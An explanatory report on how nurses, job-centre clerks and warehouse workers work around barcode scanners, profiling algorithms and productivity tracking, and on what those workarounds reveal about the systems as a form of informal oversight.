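# Frontline staff's workarounds as an informal check on automated and AI systems

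## What a workaround is and how it can act as oversight

A workaround is a way of getting work done that departs from the procedure a system prescribes, because the procedure blocks or hinders the work. Nurses, clerks, warehouse workers and plant operators all use workarounds, and did so long before their systems used machine learning. Researchers have studied the practice since the 1980s. Some see it as a hazard, and others as what keeps badly fitted software usable. Workarounds also matter for oversight, because a worker who has to go around an automated or AI system often knows where it fails, and may be the only person who does.

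In hospitals that use barcode scanning, for example, a nurse scans the drug package and the patient's wristband before giving a drug, and software compares both with the order. Suppose the wristband is soaked and will not scan. The dose is due, and someone has taped a copy of the patient's barcode to the medication cart. The nurse scans the copy, the software finds a match, and the patient gets the drug. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, found such copies on carts, doorjambs and nurses' belt rings. Wristbands failed because patients had chewed them or fluids had ruined them. A more recent review, *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, still lists faulty wristband barcodes among the obstacles in hospitals.

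The taped copy got the patient a medicine on time. It also defeated the check that the right person was in the bed, since a nurse can scan the wrong copy and get no warning from the scanner. The hospital's records show an ordinary successful scan, with no mention of the wet wristband.

### Workarounds, overrides and deviations

The nurse could also have given the drug without a confirming scan by choosing or typing a reason in the hospital's software, which stored it in a central database. This is called an override because the user rejects a system's recommendation or alert through a function the system provides. The override rate is the share of recommendations or alerts that staff override. A deviation is any difference between what a system prescribes and what staff do, including both workarounds and overrides.

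A deviation's trace is whatever record it leaves. An override usually leaves a clear trace because the system logs it. A workaround may leave no trace, or a false record of compliance. This difference matters a good deal to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work (here the hospital, not the company that developed the software). Research papers do not always distinguish overrides from workarounds. Koppel and colleagues, for example, count giving a drug without scanning it as a workaround, even when the nurse also logged an override.

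Researchers have generally used the term "workaround" loosely. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 58 studies, only 17 of which defined the term. In *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019) sorted the definitions in 84 information systems papers into five families, which do not cover the same behaviour. They then built a definition from the behaviour the papers described. In nearly every case, something blocked the designed path to a goal, and staff took another path to the same goal while the block remained. The definition at the start of this section is close to theirs.

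### What does not count

Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk's definition excludes several similar acts. A nurse who accidentally scans the wrong patient's wristband has made an error, which is not a workaround because it is unintentional. Sabotage is also excluded. One of the papers they reviewed had counted it as a workaround when a worker carried viruses from a child's computer to a workplace machine, but the system has no designed path to that goal, so there was nothing to work around. They say the same of hospital employees who, out of curiosity, opened a congresswoman's medical records after a shooting when they were not treating her.

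Workarounds for private gain are a harder case. Alter (2014) deliberately includes them in *Theory of Workarounds*, the most ambitious attempt at a general account. His definition covers any goal-driven change that people make to get past an obstacle to organisational or personal goals, and one of his categories is "lie, cheat, steal for personal benefit". He excludes mistakes and attacks by outsiders, but draws no ethical line among insiders' actions. One of his examples is a study of stroke diagnoses in two New England states, where the share of patients given the more severe and better-paid diagnosis rose from 28 to 72 percent after payment began to depend on the diagnosis.

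Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk object that a definition this broad includes acts for which there is no designed path to the same goal. Their objection seems right for the purpose of oversight. When a nurse bypasses a scanner while still trying to give the right drug to the right patient, which the scanner is supposed to ensure, her workaround is evidence about the scanner. A doctor who inflates a code provides evidence about the payment rule, and perhaps about the doctor, but little about whether the coding software works.

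The two can look identical to a deployer who reads only the data, because both can leave false entries. Alter describes a field technician who blames the customer for his own mistake by entering a false error code. He also describes call-centre agents who spoke of "lying to the computer" because the software would not otherwise let them serve the caller. Some cases are mixed even when the motive is known. Social workers at a children's service logged cases as complete while holding them for further review, which met the production target and also protected the children.

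### How staff decide to work around a system

Alter's theory mainly describes how a worker decides whether to use a workaround. The process starts when the worker sees a need for one because an obstacle stands between them and a goal. The worker then thinks of possible workarounds, which depend on what they know. A nurse who does not know that the computer can print a second barcode, for example, will not think of taping one to the cart. The worker weighs the benefits, drawbacks and risks of each option, including the chance of detection, and sometimes considers ethics. They then pick an option and act, or drop the idea. Some consequences are local, such as the patient getting the drug, and others occur elsewhere, as when a false record misleads the next person who relies on it.

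In the wristband case, it is easy to see why staff would use the taped copy. Replacing the wristband causes a delay and may require a trip down the hall. An override requires a typed explanation and adds one to a count that a manager may read. Using the taped copy takes a second and looks like compliance. It risks a mix-up between patients, but that risk is small on any one occasion and falls on the patients rather than the staff.

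Staff therefore take monitoring into account when they decide how to act. If managers watch overrides closely, some staff will prefer a workaround that leaves no record. Alter quotes an earlier study of a company whose quality-control group insisted on forms that staff could not yet fill in truthfully. Staff entered invalid data to gain time, and the study concluded that tighter control may produce more false data.

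It is uncertain how well the theory holds. Alter built it from about 300 published articles and adjusted it until it fitted their examples, so the fit is weak evidence for it, and he says that a proper test would need new cases. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk found papers that borrowed his definition but none that used the theory. Alter also found no accounts of workarounds that people considered and then abandoned. This gap matters because a ward without workarounds may have a good system, or its staff may lack the knowledge or the nerve to work around a bad one. The theory's sequence of steps is still a useful order in which to ask questions about a case, and this report uses it that way.

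### Work as imagined and work as done

Procedures run into obstacles that their designers could, it seems, have foreseen. Safety researchers explain this by distinguishing work-as-imagined, which is what people assume about how work should go, from work-as-done, which is how it goes. *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* (Hollnagel, 2017) traces the distinction to French ergonomics of the 1950s. It adds that people also imagine their own work incorrectly, but they notice within the hour and adjust. Designers and managers imagine work that others do at another time and place, usually with late or incomplete information, and they get little feedback to learn from.

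Every procedure assumes certain working conditions. The procedure for scanning a patient's wristband, for example, assumes that the wristband is dry, the wrist is accessible, the battery is charged, the network is connected and the nurse has time. Each assumption is reasonable, but on a busy ward some of them will be false at any given moment.

Hollnagel wants managers to find out what shapes the work and keep its variation within acceptable limits. He calls the gap between the procedure and the work "a source of information". He opposes forcing the work to match the procedure, and also opposes rewriting the procedure to match whatever staff happen to do, since conditions will shift again. *Work-as-Imagined and Work-as-Done*, by Hollnagel and Clay-Williams, likewise presents the two terms as a way to compare expectation with practice without deciding in advance which is right. A gap shows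 only that the procedure and the work differ. It does not show that staff know best, even though they are closest to the work. The nurse with the taped barcode, for example, was right about the wristband but was wrong, or at least careless, about the identity check.

Information of this kind reaches others only if someone reports it. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, a publication for hospitals in that state, observes that care staff often work around an obstacle to finish a task without reporting it, let alone fixing it.

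### Formal oversight and the informal check

Formal human oversight gives a named person the authority to reject what a system produces. The European Union's AI Act requires a version of this for high-risk systems. In the European Commission's text of the Act, *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output", and *Article 26* requires deployers to choose people with the competence, training and authority to do so. These requirements will apply to most stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

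In this picture of oversight, a reviewer looks at an output and decides whether to accept it. Research has also treated oversight this way. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who work with AI agents, finds that most earlier work either argues about oversight in the abstract or tests people on artificial checking tasks. Researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in their real jobs.

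Staff who work around a system also check it, though nobody assigned them that job. In a 1980s case that Alter retells, engineering analysts knew from experience that their software gave wrong answers for pipes carrying hot fluid, so they entered the temperatures as though the pipes would run cold. This was close to formal review in substance, because the analysts had found a fault in the computer's output and corrected for it every time. The corrections worked, but they also hid the fault from any reviewer who saw only the final figures.

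Compared with a formal overseer, the analysts and the nurse lack authority. They can fix the case in front of them but cannot change the software or stop others from relying on it. They also lack a record of their checks. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of what workers need from workplace AI, cites research on warehouse workers who subvert the metrics that measure them while appearing to comply, and nobody can count a check that looks like compliance. Usually, there is also nobody whose job is to hear about the obstacle and act on it. *Frontstage Mediation Work* (Sohn, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) describes the result in automated ride-pooling, where frontline workers absorb the mismatch between what the algorithm decides and what passengers expect, and much of this labour is invisible.

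Workarounds can persist even when people with some power to act know about them. Koppel and colleagues insist that barcode workarounds were "neither rare nor secret". Hospital committees routinely discussed them, and vendors knew of many. Koppel and colleagues blame their persistence on, among other things, faith in the technology and oversight scattered across many units. A recipient therefore has to act on what they learn about workarounds.

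Calling a workaround "oversight" is fair if the word refers to the information the workaround provides and does not imply approval of the act. A workaround can remove a protection as easily as it can expose a fault, and the taped barcode does both. Debono and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about nursing in general, where workarounds sometimes keep care going and sometimes endanger it. A deployer can remove every taped barcode and still learn from them that water damages the wristbands.

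### When the system learns

A rigid system does not change its behaviour in response to data from use, so it treats the thousandth scan of a taped barcode the same as the first. An adaptive system does, through automatic retraining or regular revision by people. Whether a system is adaptive depends on the whole arrangement more than on the software. A plain barcode scanner becomes part of an adaptive system if a committee reads the override log every month and changes the settings accordingly.

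Rigid software has the advantage that it doesn't learn from false records, so they do no further harm inside it. An adaptive system does learn from them. If staff scan copies of wristbands kept on a cart, the system can treat a thousand successful scans as evidence that the wristbands work.

A deployer, or the update process it has set up, can treat deviations in three ways. The first is to respond, which means finding the reason for a deviation and repairing the fault it reveals. Koppel and colleagues give a modest example. Scanner and cart batteries kept failing, so staff began charging them continually, which made them fail sooner. One hospital group responded by replacing the batteries in every machine.

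To co-opt a deviation is to absorb it into the system without examining the reason for it or giving staff a say. For example, if scanning software learned what normal use looks like from past scans, then after enough scans of taped barcodes it would treat a drug scan and a patient scan one second apart, both at the cart, as standard. The workaround would become part of the system without anyone asking why staff weren't scanning the wristband.

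Suppressing a workaround means making it harder, riskier or less visible while the reason for it remains. A hospital does this if it bans copied barcodes and disciplines the nurses who use them but keeps buying the same wristbands. Koppel and colleagues doubt that repeating rules or adding new ones reduces workarounds. In the hospitals they studied, some drug barcodes would not scan because they were covered by labels reminding staff to scan them.

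These categories depend on what happens to the reason behind the workaround, so official acceptance can fall under either of the first two. *Workarounds as Generative Mechanisms*, a study of how workarounds spread through organisations, finds that with suitable governance they can become official procedure or prompt a redesign that removes the original misfit. Acceptance counts as a response if someone has looked into why staff use the workaround. Suppression is sometimes defensible for a while. A hospital that fears mix-ups between patients may reasonably remove the copies today and get better wristbands next month, provided it does get them.

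### From obstacle to effect

The path from the soaked wristband to the hospital's response has six steps: obstacle, act, trace, interpretation, change to the system, and effect on staff. The obstacle prompts an act, which may leave a trace. A person or a piece of software then has to interpret the trace, and may wrongly take a successful scan as evidence that the wristband works, or a run of overrides as evidence that the nurse is careless. The interpretation may or may not lead to a change in the system. Any change then alters the staff's work and may create their next obstacle.

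The links also take very different amounts of time. In Alter's account, a worker improvises in seconds or minutes, a group turns the improvisation into routine over days or weeks, and planned change takes months or years. By the time a committee discusses the taped barcode, newer nurses may have learned it as the normal way to give a drug, and the people who remember the wet wristband may have moved to another ward.

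## How nurses work around medication systems

Barcode medication administration, the procedure in the wristband example, is meant to confirm what nurses call the five rights: the right patient, drug, dose, route and time. At the hospitals that Koppel and colleagues studied, it had seven steps. The nurse scanned her badge to log in, collected the drugs from a supply area, and checked their labels against the patient's electronic medication record. She then scanned each drug, scanned the patient's wristband, gave the drugs and recorded that she had given them. The software compared codes using fixed rules, without machine learning, and raised an alert if a drug did not match the order or the patient. The nurse could then correct the mistake or override the alert.

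Hospitals want such a check because errors at the bedside are common and nobody later in the process can catch them. *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings*, a 2025 study protocol, cites an estimate of 37 million administration errors a year in English hospitals, 2.8 million of them moderate or severe. It also summarises four systematic reviews, which suggest that scanning may reduce errors involving the wrong drug, dose, patient or route but does little to reduce timing errors. Results vary widely between studies, possibly because hospitals use the systems differently.

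### Where each step fails

Every step depends on conditions that a ward cannot always supply. Koppel and colleagues found these failures, among others:

| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Log in | The scanner is missing or broken, its battery is flat, or the network is down |
| Collect the drugs | The pharmacy sends two 20 mg tablets, but the scanner accepts only the barcode of a 40 mg tablet |
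| Check the record | A doctor has given an urgent order aloud and nobody has entered it yet |
| Scan the drug | The barcode is torn or smudged, or the patient brought the drug from home and it has none |
| Scan the patient | The patient is asleep, agitated or under sterile drapes |
| Give the drug | The patient refuses it after the nurse has recorded it as given |
| Record the dose | The software asks for the entry straight after the scan, while the nurse is still crushing the tablet |

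Only some of these problems are equipment faults. A scanner that rejects two 20 mg tablets for a 40 mg dose is working as designed, and the pharmacy acted properly in sending what it had in stock. The nurse has to resolve the mismatch, usually while a patient waits.

### Fifteen workarounds and their causes

Koppel and colleagues studied workarounds from 2003 to 2006 at a teaching hospital in the American Midwest and at four hospitals of one health system on the East Coast. They combined five methods because each alone would have missed some workarounds. They watched and shadowed nurses at two of the hospitals, interviewed staff and managers, and took part in meetings about the system. At the Midwestern hospital, a team that included nurses, pharmacists and engineers mapped the whole medication process and listed 202 ways it could fail, 92 of them related to scanning. Finally, the researchers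 read a month of override logs from the four East Coast hospitals.

The researchers identified 15 types of workaround. In seven, the nurse or doctor skips a step, such as checking the label or scanning the wristband. In one, the nurse records the dose before giving it. In the other seven, which include the taped barcode, staff change a step or add one without permission. Three more examples show how an obstacle can lead to an error.

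Some computer carts are too big for the patient's room or have to stay plugged into a hallway socket. The nurse scans the drugs in the hallway, then takes them and the scanner to the bedside and scans the patient's wristband. She has completed every required scan, but if she has the wrong patient, the alert appears on the cart, where she can't see it.

When a dose comes in several packets, such as four 50 mg tablets, the nurse is supposed to scan each barcode, but it is quicker to scan one packet four times. The software then cannot detect whether an unscanned packet holds a similar-looking tablet of another drug or strength.

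In the third example, the hospital buys morphine in 10 mg syringes, but the order is for 4 mg. Recording a partial dose takes extra steps, so some nurses inject 4 mg and leave the record at 10 mg. The patient gets the right dose, but the next doctor to read the record will think the patient received two and a half times as much, and may use that figure to decide on further pain relief.

Koppel and colleagues counted 31 types of cause for the 15 workarounds. Twelve were organisational, such as stocking policy, training and staffing, and 11 concerned the technology. The rest came from the task, the patient or the building. A single workaround could have many causes. Giving a drug without scanning it, for instance, was linked to 19 of the 31. A hospital that buys better batteries may therefore remove one reason for skipping scans but see little change in how often nurses skip them.

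The study's best-known figures come from the override logs. In one month, the four hospitals recorded 307,698 drug administrations, and staff overrode the drug check in 31,772 of them (10.3 percent). They overrode the patient check 6,035 of 142,203 times (4.2 percent). Missing or unreadable wristbands explained 3,631 of the patient overrides. For roughly three quarters of the drug overrides, the log recorded little more than that the barcode would not scan. Koppel and colleagues warn against treating these figures as the frequency of workarounds, since they count only the times a nurse used the override function.

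### What observers saw at the bedside

Later researchers counted workarounds by going on drug rounds with nurses. The largest of these studies is *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020). It covers four Dutch hospitals, half of those in the country that used barcode scanning when the researchers planned the work. Between 2014 and 2016, three pharmacy students accompanied 272 nurses. The nurses knew they were being watched, but not exactly what the students were recording. After each round, the students compared their notes with the ward's procedures.

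One study found that nurses used at least one workaround in 3,633 of 5,793 drug administrations, or 62.7 percent. Of the workarounds, 36 percent were procedural, such as giving the drug without scanning anything. In another 28 percent, the nurse did not scan the patient, usually because the patient was not wearing a wristband. A further 11 percent involved how nurses scanned the drugs, such as scanning them ahead of time or for several patients at once, or ignoring an alert.

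Nurses used workarounds in 85 percent of administrations when each had six or more patients, compared with 45 percent when each had five or fewer. After adjusting for other risk factors, van der Veen and colleagues estimated that the odds of a workaround (the number of administrations with one divided by the number without) were 5.6 times as high in the busier group. The odds were also 3.6 times as high in the evening round as in the morning round, and somewhat higher for drugs that nurses seldom handled or did not give by mouth. Nurses' experience made no detectable difference.

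The staffing result may partly reflect differences between hospitals rather than workload, because average patient numbers per nurse ranged from four at one hospital to seven at another, and each hospital had different software. Still, the evening result also suggests that nurses skip steps when they are short of time, but a missing wristband is an obstacle however many nurses are on duty.

*Barcode medication administration technology use in hospital practice* (Mulac, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2021) reports on a study of two wards in a 700-bed Norwegian hospital. A pharmacist and a pharmacy student watched 44 nurses give 884 drugs to 213 patients. They counted every departure from hospital policy, including mistakes as well as workarounds. These deviations affected 66 percent of patients when staff prepared the drugs and 71 percent when nurses gave them.

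Nurses left 29 percent of the drugs unscanned, mostly because 22 percent of all the drugs came without a barcode. More discipline on the ward could not have prevented those missed scans. Nurses scanned 91 percent of the drugs that had barcodes.

The Norwegian study also shows how one person's deviation can create problems for the next. Nurses on the previous shift usually filled each patient's drawer in the cart. The drawers were too small for eye drops, inhalers and infusion bags, so staff routinely left these out and fetched them during the round. At least one item was missing from the drawer for 80 of the 213 patients. Nurses ran back and forth to a distant medication room, and 25 patients missed a drug altogether.

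### Why the rates differ so much

The figures from the three studies range from 4 to 71 percent, but they do not measure the same thing.

| Study | Source of the count | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koppel and colleagues | Override log | Patient checks overridden | 4.2% |
| Koppel and colleagues | Override log | Drug administrations overridden | 10.3% |
| Mulac and colleagues | Observers | Drugs not scanned | 29% |
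| van der Veen and colleagues | Observers | Drug administrations with at least one workaround | 62.7% |
| Mulac and colleagues | Observers | Patients with at least one deviation while receiving drugs | 71% |

The gap exists partly because many workarounds, like the taped barcode, look like correct use in a log. If a nurse scans one packet four times instead of scanning all four packets, the log shows four valid scans, but an observer would see that she skipped three packets. Scanning in the hallway and scanning ahead can also look normal in the log.

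Deviation rates also depend on whether a study counts patients or drugs. Mulac and colleagues' 71 percent is a share of patients, who received about four drugs each. If each drug had an independent one-in-four chance of a deviation, a patient with four drugs would have a 32 percent chance (0.75 to the fourth power) of having no deviations, and 68 percent of patients would have at least one. A rate of about 25 percent per drug and one of about 70 percent per patient can therefore describe the same ward. This is only a rough guide, because real deviations cluster.

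Nurses on the European wards also seem to have scanned less than the American nurses, so these differences in method do not explain everything. Missed scans can be compared more closely, because the American software required an override whenever a nurse recorded a drug without scanning it. The American nurses bypassed the drug scan 10.3 percent of the time, against 29 percent in Norway and perhaps as much as 23 percent in the Netherlands, if most of the procedural workarounds there were missed scans. They bypassed the wristband scan 4.2 percent of the time, while the Norwegian nurses left 20 percent of wristbands unscanned. Drugs without barcodes account for part of the lower scanning in Europe. None of the three studies counted workarounds from both logs and observation on the same ward, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap comes from the method and how much from the hospitals.

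The workaround rates found by observation are probably too low. Some of the Norwegian nurses told the observers they were scanning because someone was watching. Van der Veen and colleagues accept that their student observers may have missed some workarounds, though they expect the students' presence had little effect on the nurses.

A low override rate is therefore weak evidence that staff follow the procedure. The Norwegian hospital lacked even this evidence, because its system provided no override logs or scanning statistics.

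### How nurses justify workarounds

*I know I shouldn't but …*, by Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025), examines how nurses reconcile workarounds with their training, which counting workarounds does not explain. A researcher observed 91 full or partial shifts on six wards across two Australian hospitals, and the study also used interviews and focus groups. It involved 113 people, most of them nurses. The wards used electronic medication records, and nurses were supposed to wheel a laptop to the bedside and check each drug and patient against the screen. The fieldwork appears to be much older than the paper, judging by ethics approval numbers that seem to date from 2009 and 2010.

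These nurses often described a workaround as part of being a good nurse, meaning one who is quick, safe, attentive to the patient and helpful to colleagues. One left the computer outside the room of a patient with an infection, explaining that she had to weigh the risk of spreading resistant bacteria against doing the full set of drug checks. Nurses in this position often added a second workaround to limit the danger of the first. Some wrote the drugs' names on paper or labelled the medicine cups with the patient's details. Others had a colleague stand in the doorway and read the record aloud.

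Nurses often cited lack of time to justify workarounds. Hospital policy required two nurses to go to the bedside for certain drugs. One nurse said that patients would die waiting for their medicines if nurses did this for every intravenous drug, but that a second nurse always came for the more dangerous ones. She was ranking the rules by how much protection she thought each one gave. Nobody had checked her ranking, though it may have been sound.

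Nurses also cared about looking competent. At one hospital, the software displayed a warning about overdue drugs next to the patient's name on the ward list, where colleagues could see it, and nurses described the warning as a sign of personal failure. At the other hospital, where a team shared the work and the warning appeared only when someone opened the patient's own record, nurses mostly took it as a reminder. The researcher recorded nurses marking late drugs as "delayed", which removed the warning. This workaround protects the nurse's reputation but has no obvious benefit for the patient.

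Most of the nurses felt torn about using workarounds. They lowered their voices when discussing them and called them "dodgy" or "naughty". One told an interviewer that she never used workarounds, although the researcher had seen her do so, and then agreed in a focus group that they were a normal part of the job. Interviews and surveys alone are therefore a poor way to find out how common workarounds are.

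Ward custom strongly influenced whether nurses used workarounds. Nurses who moved between wards said they followed the local rules, and staff on some wards disapproved of workarounds. Colleagues elsewhere remarked that nurses on one such ward worked through their breaks and stayed late. Grailey, Hussain and Wylleman (2023), in *Understanding the facilitators and barriers to barcode medication administration by nursing staff*, found a similar pattern with scanning. Nurses on wards with high and low scanning rates reported the same barriers, which suggests that team culture explained the difference in rates.

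### Whether workarounds harm patients

Skipping a scan removes a check that catches mistakes. Over one year at the East Coast hospitals in Koppel and colleagues' study, staff apparently responded to 23,828 mismatch alerts by changing the drug or the patient instead of overriding the alert, nearly four for every 1,000 checks. In Norway, scanning stopped nurses from giving a wrongly prepared drug to 11 of the 213 patients. At a Dutch university hospital, errors fell from 19.5 to 15.8 percent of administrations after it introduced scanning together with automated dispensing, according to *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning*. This is consistent with scanning preventing errors, but the study had no comparison group and could not separate the effects of the two changes.

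The most direct evidence of harm comes from the Dutch observers' data. Van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018), in *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*, found that the odds of a medication error were about three times as high when the nurse had used a workaround. (The abstract reports workarounds in 66 percent of administrations, although the 2020 paper gives 62.7 percent for the same data.) But in 78 percent of the errors, the patient did not get the drug. Skipping a scan doesn't in itself make a nurse skip a dose, but a heavy workload may well lead a nurse to do both. Only 8 percent of the errors involved a drug that nobody had ordered, and 6 percent a wrong dose, which are the kinds of error that scanning is best placed to prevent.

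Following the procedure can also hurt patients. An urgent drug may come too late if the nurse first has to find a working scanner, and a cart wheeled into an isolation room can carry an infection out. Koppel and colleagues listed the errors that each type of workaround makes possible, but did not measure whether any patient was harmed.

In *When do workarounds help or hurt patient outcomes?*, Tucker, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested whether the effect of workarounds on patients depends on how well the hospital supplies its wards. They surveyed 4,741 American nurses about how often colleagues on their unit used workarounds, such as taking supplies from another unit or marking routine laboratory tests as urgent. They also asked how often supplies, equipment or helpers were missing when the nurses needed them. They then matched the answers with audits of bedsores in 21,965 patient assessments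 at 56 hospitals. Bedsores are a reasonable measure of nursing care because nurses can usually prevent them by inspecting the skin and turning the patient every two hours, which takes time.

Tucker and colleagues found no statistically significant overall link between workarounds and bedsores, but a pattern appeared when they accounted for supply failures. In their model, each extra point on the five-point workaround scale changes the logarithm of a patient's expected number of bedsores by 2.41 − 0.67F, where F is the unit's supply failure score, also from 1 to 5. When F is low, this change is positive, so more workarounds go with more bedsores. On units with very few failures (F of about 1.9), a rise of one standard deviation in workarounds was associated with an increase of about half in the expected number of bedsores.

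The model predicts fewer bedsores with more workarounds only when F exceeds about 3.6, well above the average of 2.9. This is what one would expect if nurses were making up for a hospital that fails to supply them, but this part of the result was not statistically significant. The study gives fair support to the view that workarounds are a bad sign on a well-supplied unit, but only weak evidence that they help on a badly supplied one.

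Tucker and colleagues' explanation is that nurses who face few obstacles use workarounds mainly to save time. A narrower analysis fits this explanation. Workarounds that broke rules to save time, such as using another patient's medication, showed the same pattern as the full scale, while borrowing supplies from another unit had no clear link with bedsores. The survey did not ask about time pressure, though, and a well-supplied unit can still have too few nurses. The researchers did control for nursing hours per patient, which made little difference.

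Bedsores are also very different from drug errors. A workaround that saves ten minutes might give a nurse time to turn a patient and still cause a drug error. In an earlier laboratory experiment by Tucker, some nurses who improvised with the wrong syringe gave a simulated patient ten times the insulin ordered. The Dutch data might help show whether supply failures make the same difference to medication errors, since the observers recorded both the workaround and the error, and often the obstacle.

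## How clerks, warehouse workers and operators work around their systems

The nurses in these studies mostly shared the purpose of the scanner they bypassed. Other workers often share less of their systems' purpose. Software may time a warehouse worker's every scan, or make a decision that a clerk has to defend to the person it affects. These workers have more kinds of reasons to work around their systems, and anyone who wants to learn from a workaround needs to know the reason for it.

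### Office staff and unsuitable software

Gasser (1986) studied everyday computer use in several organisations. His paper, *The Integration of Computing and Routine Work*, gives an early classification of three ways staff dealt with unsuitable software. Some fitted the work and the software to each other, for example by changing their schedules. Some augmented the software with extra work, such as checking its results by hand. Others worked around it, using it in ways its designers had not intended or doing the job without it. His cases included the engineering analysts who entered false temperatures for hot pipes.

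Only working around departs from the prescribed procedure. A clerk who spends an hour each morning cleaning up data so that the software will accept it is following the rules, so a count of deviations would miss her. Gasser also found organisations that relied on systems with well-known, recurring errors. Their staff kept manual or duplicate records instead of getting the software changed. A count of workarounds can therefore understate how badly a system fits the work.

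Workarounds can also increase as staff get better at using a system. In *Enacting Integrated Information Technology*, Boudreau and Robey (2005) followed a large government agency after it introduced an enterprise resource planning system, a single package that links the work of many departments. Staff at first avoided the system as much as they could, which Boudreau and Robey call inertia. Later they worked around its constraints in unintended ways (reinvention), even though such a system seems to leave staff little freedom.

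In between, staff learned the system by improvising, with encouragement from project leaders, colleagues and expert "power users". This fits Alter's point that workers can only use the workarounds they can think of. It also means that if there are few workarounds in the first few months, the reason may be only that staff are barely using the system. The study describes a single agency, so the order of events may differ elsewhere.

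### Polish job centres

Job centres in Poland used an automated system from 2014 to 2019 to decide what help each unemployed person could apply for, according to GISWatch, a publication on technology and human rights. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes how it worked. The system gave a score from 0 to 8 to each of 24 pieces of information, including age, disability and time out of work. A clerk collected much of this in a computer-based interview. The questions sounded open, but the clerk had to choose from fixed answers, including 22 for the main obstacle to returning to work.

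The total score put each person in one of three profiles. Profile I, with 2 percent of the unemployed, was for people who supposedly needed little help. Profile II, with 65 percent, gave access to the widest range of programmes, and profile III, with 33 percent, gave access to far fewer.

The government had presented the algorithm as advisory and left the final decision to the clerk. But in a 2015 report for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz found that clerks changed fewer than one in a hundred results. A ministry official who saw only this figure could easily have concluded that the clerks agreed with the algorithm.

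In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to study why clerks who were critical of an algorithm still hesitated to override it. They trace this reluctance partly to an ambiguous policy that came with electronic surveillance, and partly to the managers and working conditions in each office. They also found that clerks worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it.

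HIIG reports that some clerks treated the computer's result as final, others used it as one part of a wider assessment, and a third group adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person expected. This third practice seems to be a workaround. Since clerks recorded the answers that determined the score, they could presumably adjust the profile by choosing different answers. The log would then show that the clerk had accepted the algorithm's result, although she had in effect chosen it herself.

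The low override rate therefore reflected both real deference and hidden disagreement, in unknown proportions. It also didn't show that the algorithm was sound. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the algorithm's data on the unemployed were unreliable and that its designers had misapplied the underlying statistical model. The designers had also fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of the results of their analyses. If clerks were adjusting answers, their workarounds may have made the data even less reliable.

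Much research attributes people's failure to override automated systems to limits of human judgment, such as a tendency to trust computers too much. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that this explanation leaves out the clerk's surroundings. She groups the influences in the Polish case under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. On this view, training clerks to be more sceptical would achieve little in an office where an override gets them into trouble. The override figures played no part in the system's eventual withdrawal, which followed a legal challenge in which the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it on data protection grounds.

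### Warehouse workers' tricks

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) describes how the system that directs work in an Amazon warehouse also measures the workers. Workers scan their badges to log in, then scan almost everything they handle. The software uses the time between scans to calculate a "rate", the number of items a worker handles per hour. According to workers' online discussions, managers expect a rate of over 200 from new pickers, who fetch items from the shelves, and 420 in peak season. Workers who fall short can lose their jobs.

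If a worker scans nothing for a few minutes, the system records "time off task", which the worker may have to explain to a manager. The cause can be a stopped conveyor or a scanner that logged the worker out. Managers can correct the record, but workers said that whether a manager does so depends partly on how well the two get on.

Cheon and Erickson could not observe the warehouses, so Cheon spent a year reading three online communities run by Amazon workers for two or three hours a week, followed by two periods of at least 20 hours a week. She also interviewed 16 workers from 16 warehouses in 12 American states. Many others refused, citing confidentiality agreements or suspecting that she worked for Amazon. The study therefore relies on what workers chose to share, with no company data to check it against, and Cheon and Erickson suspect that interviewees kept some tricks to themselves.

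"Tricks" is the workers' own word. Several of them raise a worker's rate:

- **Cherry-picking.** A picker whose next items are far apart logs out of the scanner and waits five minutes. The system gives the route to someone else, and the picker logs back in and probably gets a better one.
- **Virtual picking.** A picker with a printer on her cart prints the barcodes of the items and their locations, then scans them all in one place instead of walking to each shelf.
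- **Batch scanning.** A worker shelving ten copies of a book is supposed to scan the book, shelve it and scan the shelf ten times over. He scans one copy and the shelf ten times, then puts all ten copies on the shelf together.
- **Pick and choose.** A picker starts with a large order of chocolate bars, which pushes the rate up, and so gains time for bulky items such as popcorn machines.

Virtual picking closely resembles the nurse's use of a taped barcode, and batch scanning is almost the same as scanning one drug packet four times. In each case the worker scans a barcode to meet the software's requirement without doing the check or movement that the scan is meant to confirm. The consequences differ, because an unscanned packet might hold the wrong drug, whereas ten identical books still end up on the right shelf if the worker has counted correctly.

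Other tricks give workers more rest. Some pickers open a menu on the picking screen before going to the bathroom because this stops the clock that shows the time since the last scan. Some workers leave an item one scan short of completion when a break begins and scan it when they return, which gains them the time they would have spent processing the next item. A few workers reportedly used a false GPS location to clock in before they arrived.

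These tricks reveal different problems. "Pick and choose" shows that the rate doesn't account enough for an item's size. Virtual picking may show that the computer's routes are poor, because the picker who described it complained of repeated trips back and forth. Cherry-picking also points to bad routes, but workers who do it leave those routes to a colleague. The false GPS location shows only that the clocking-in software is easy to fool.

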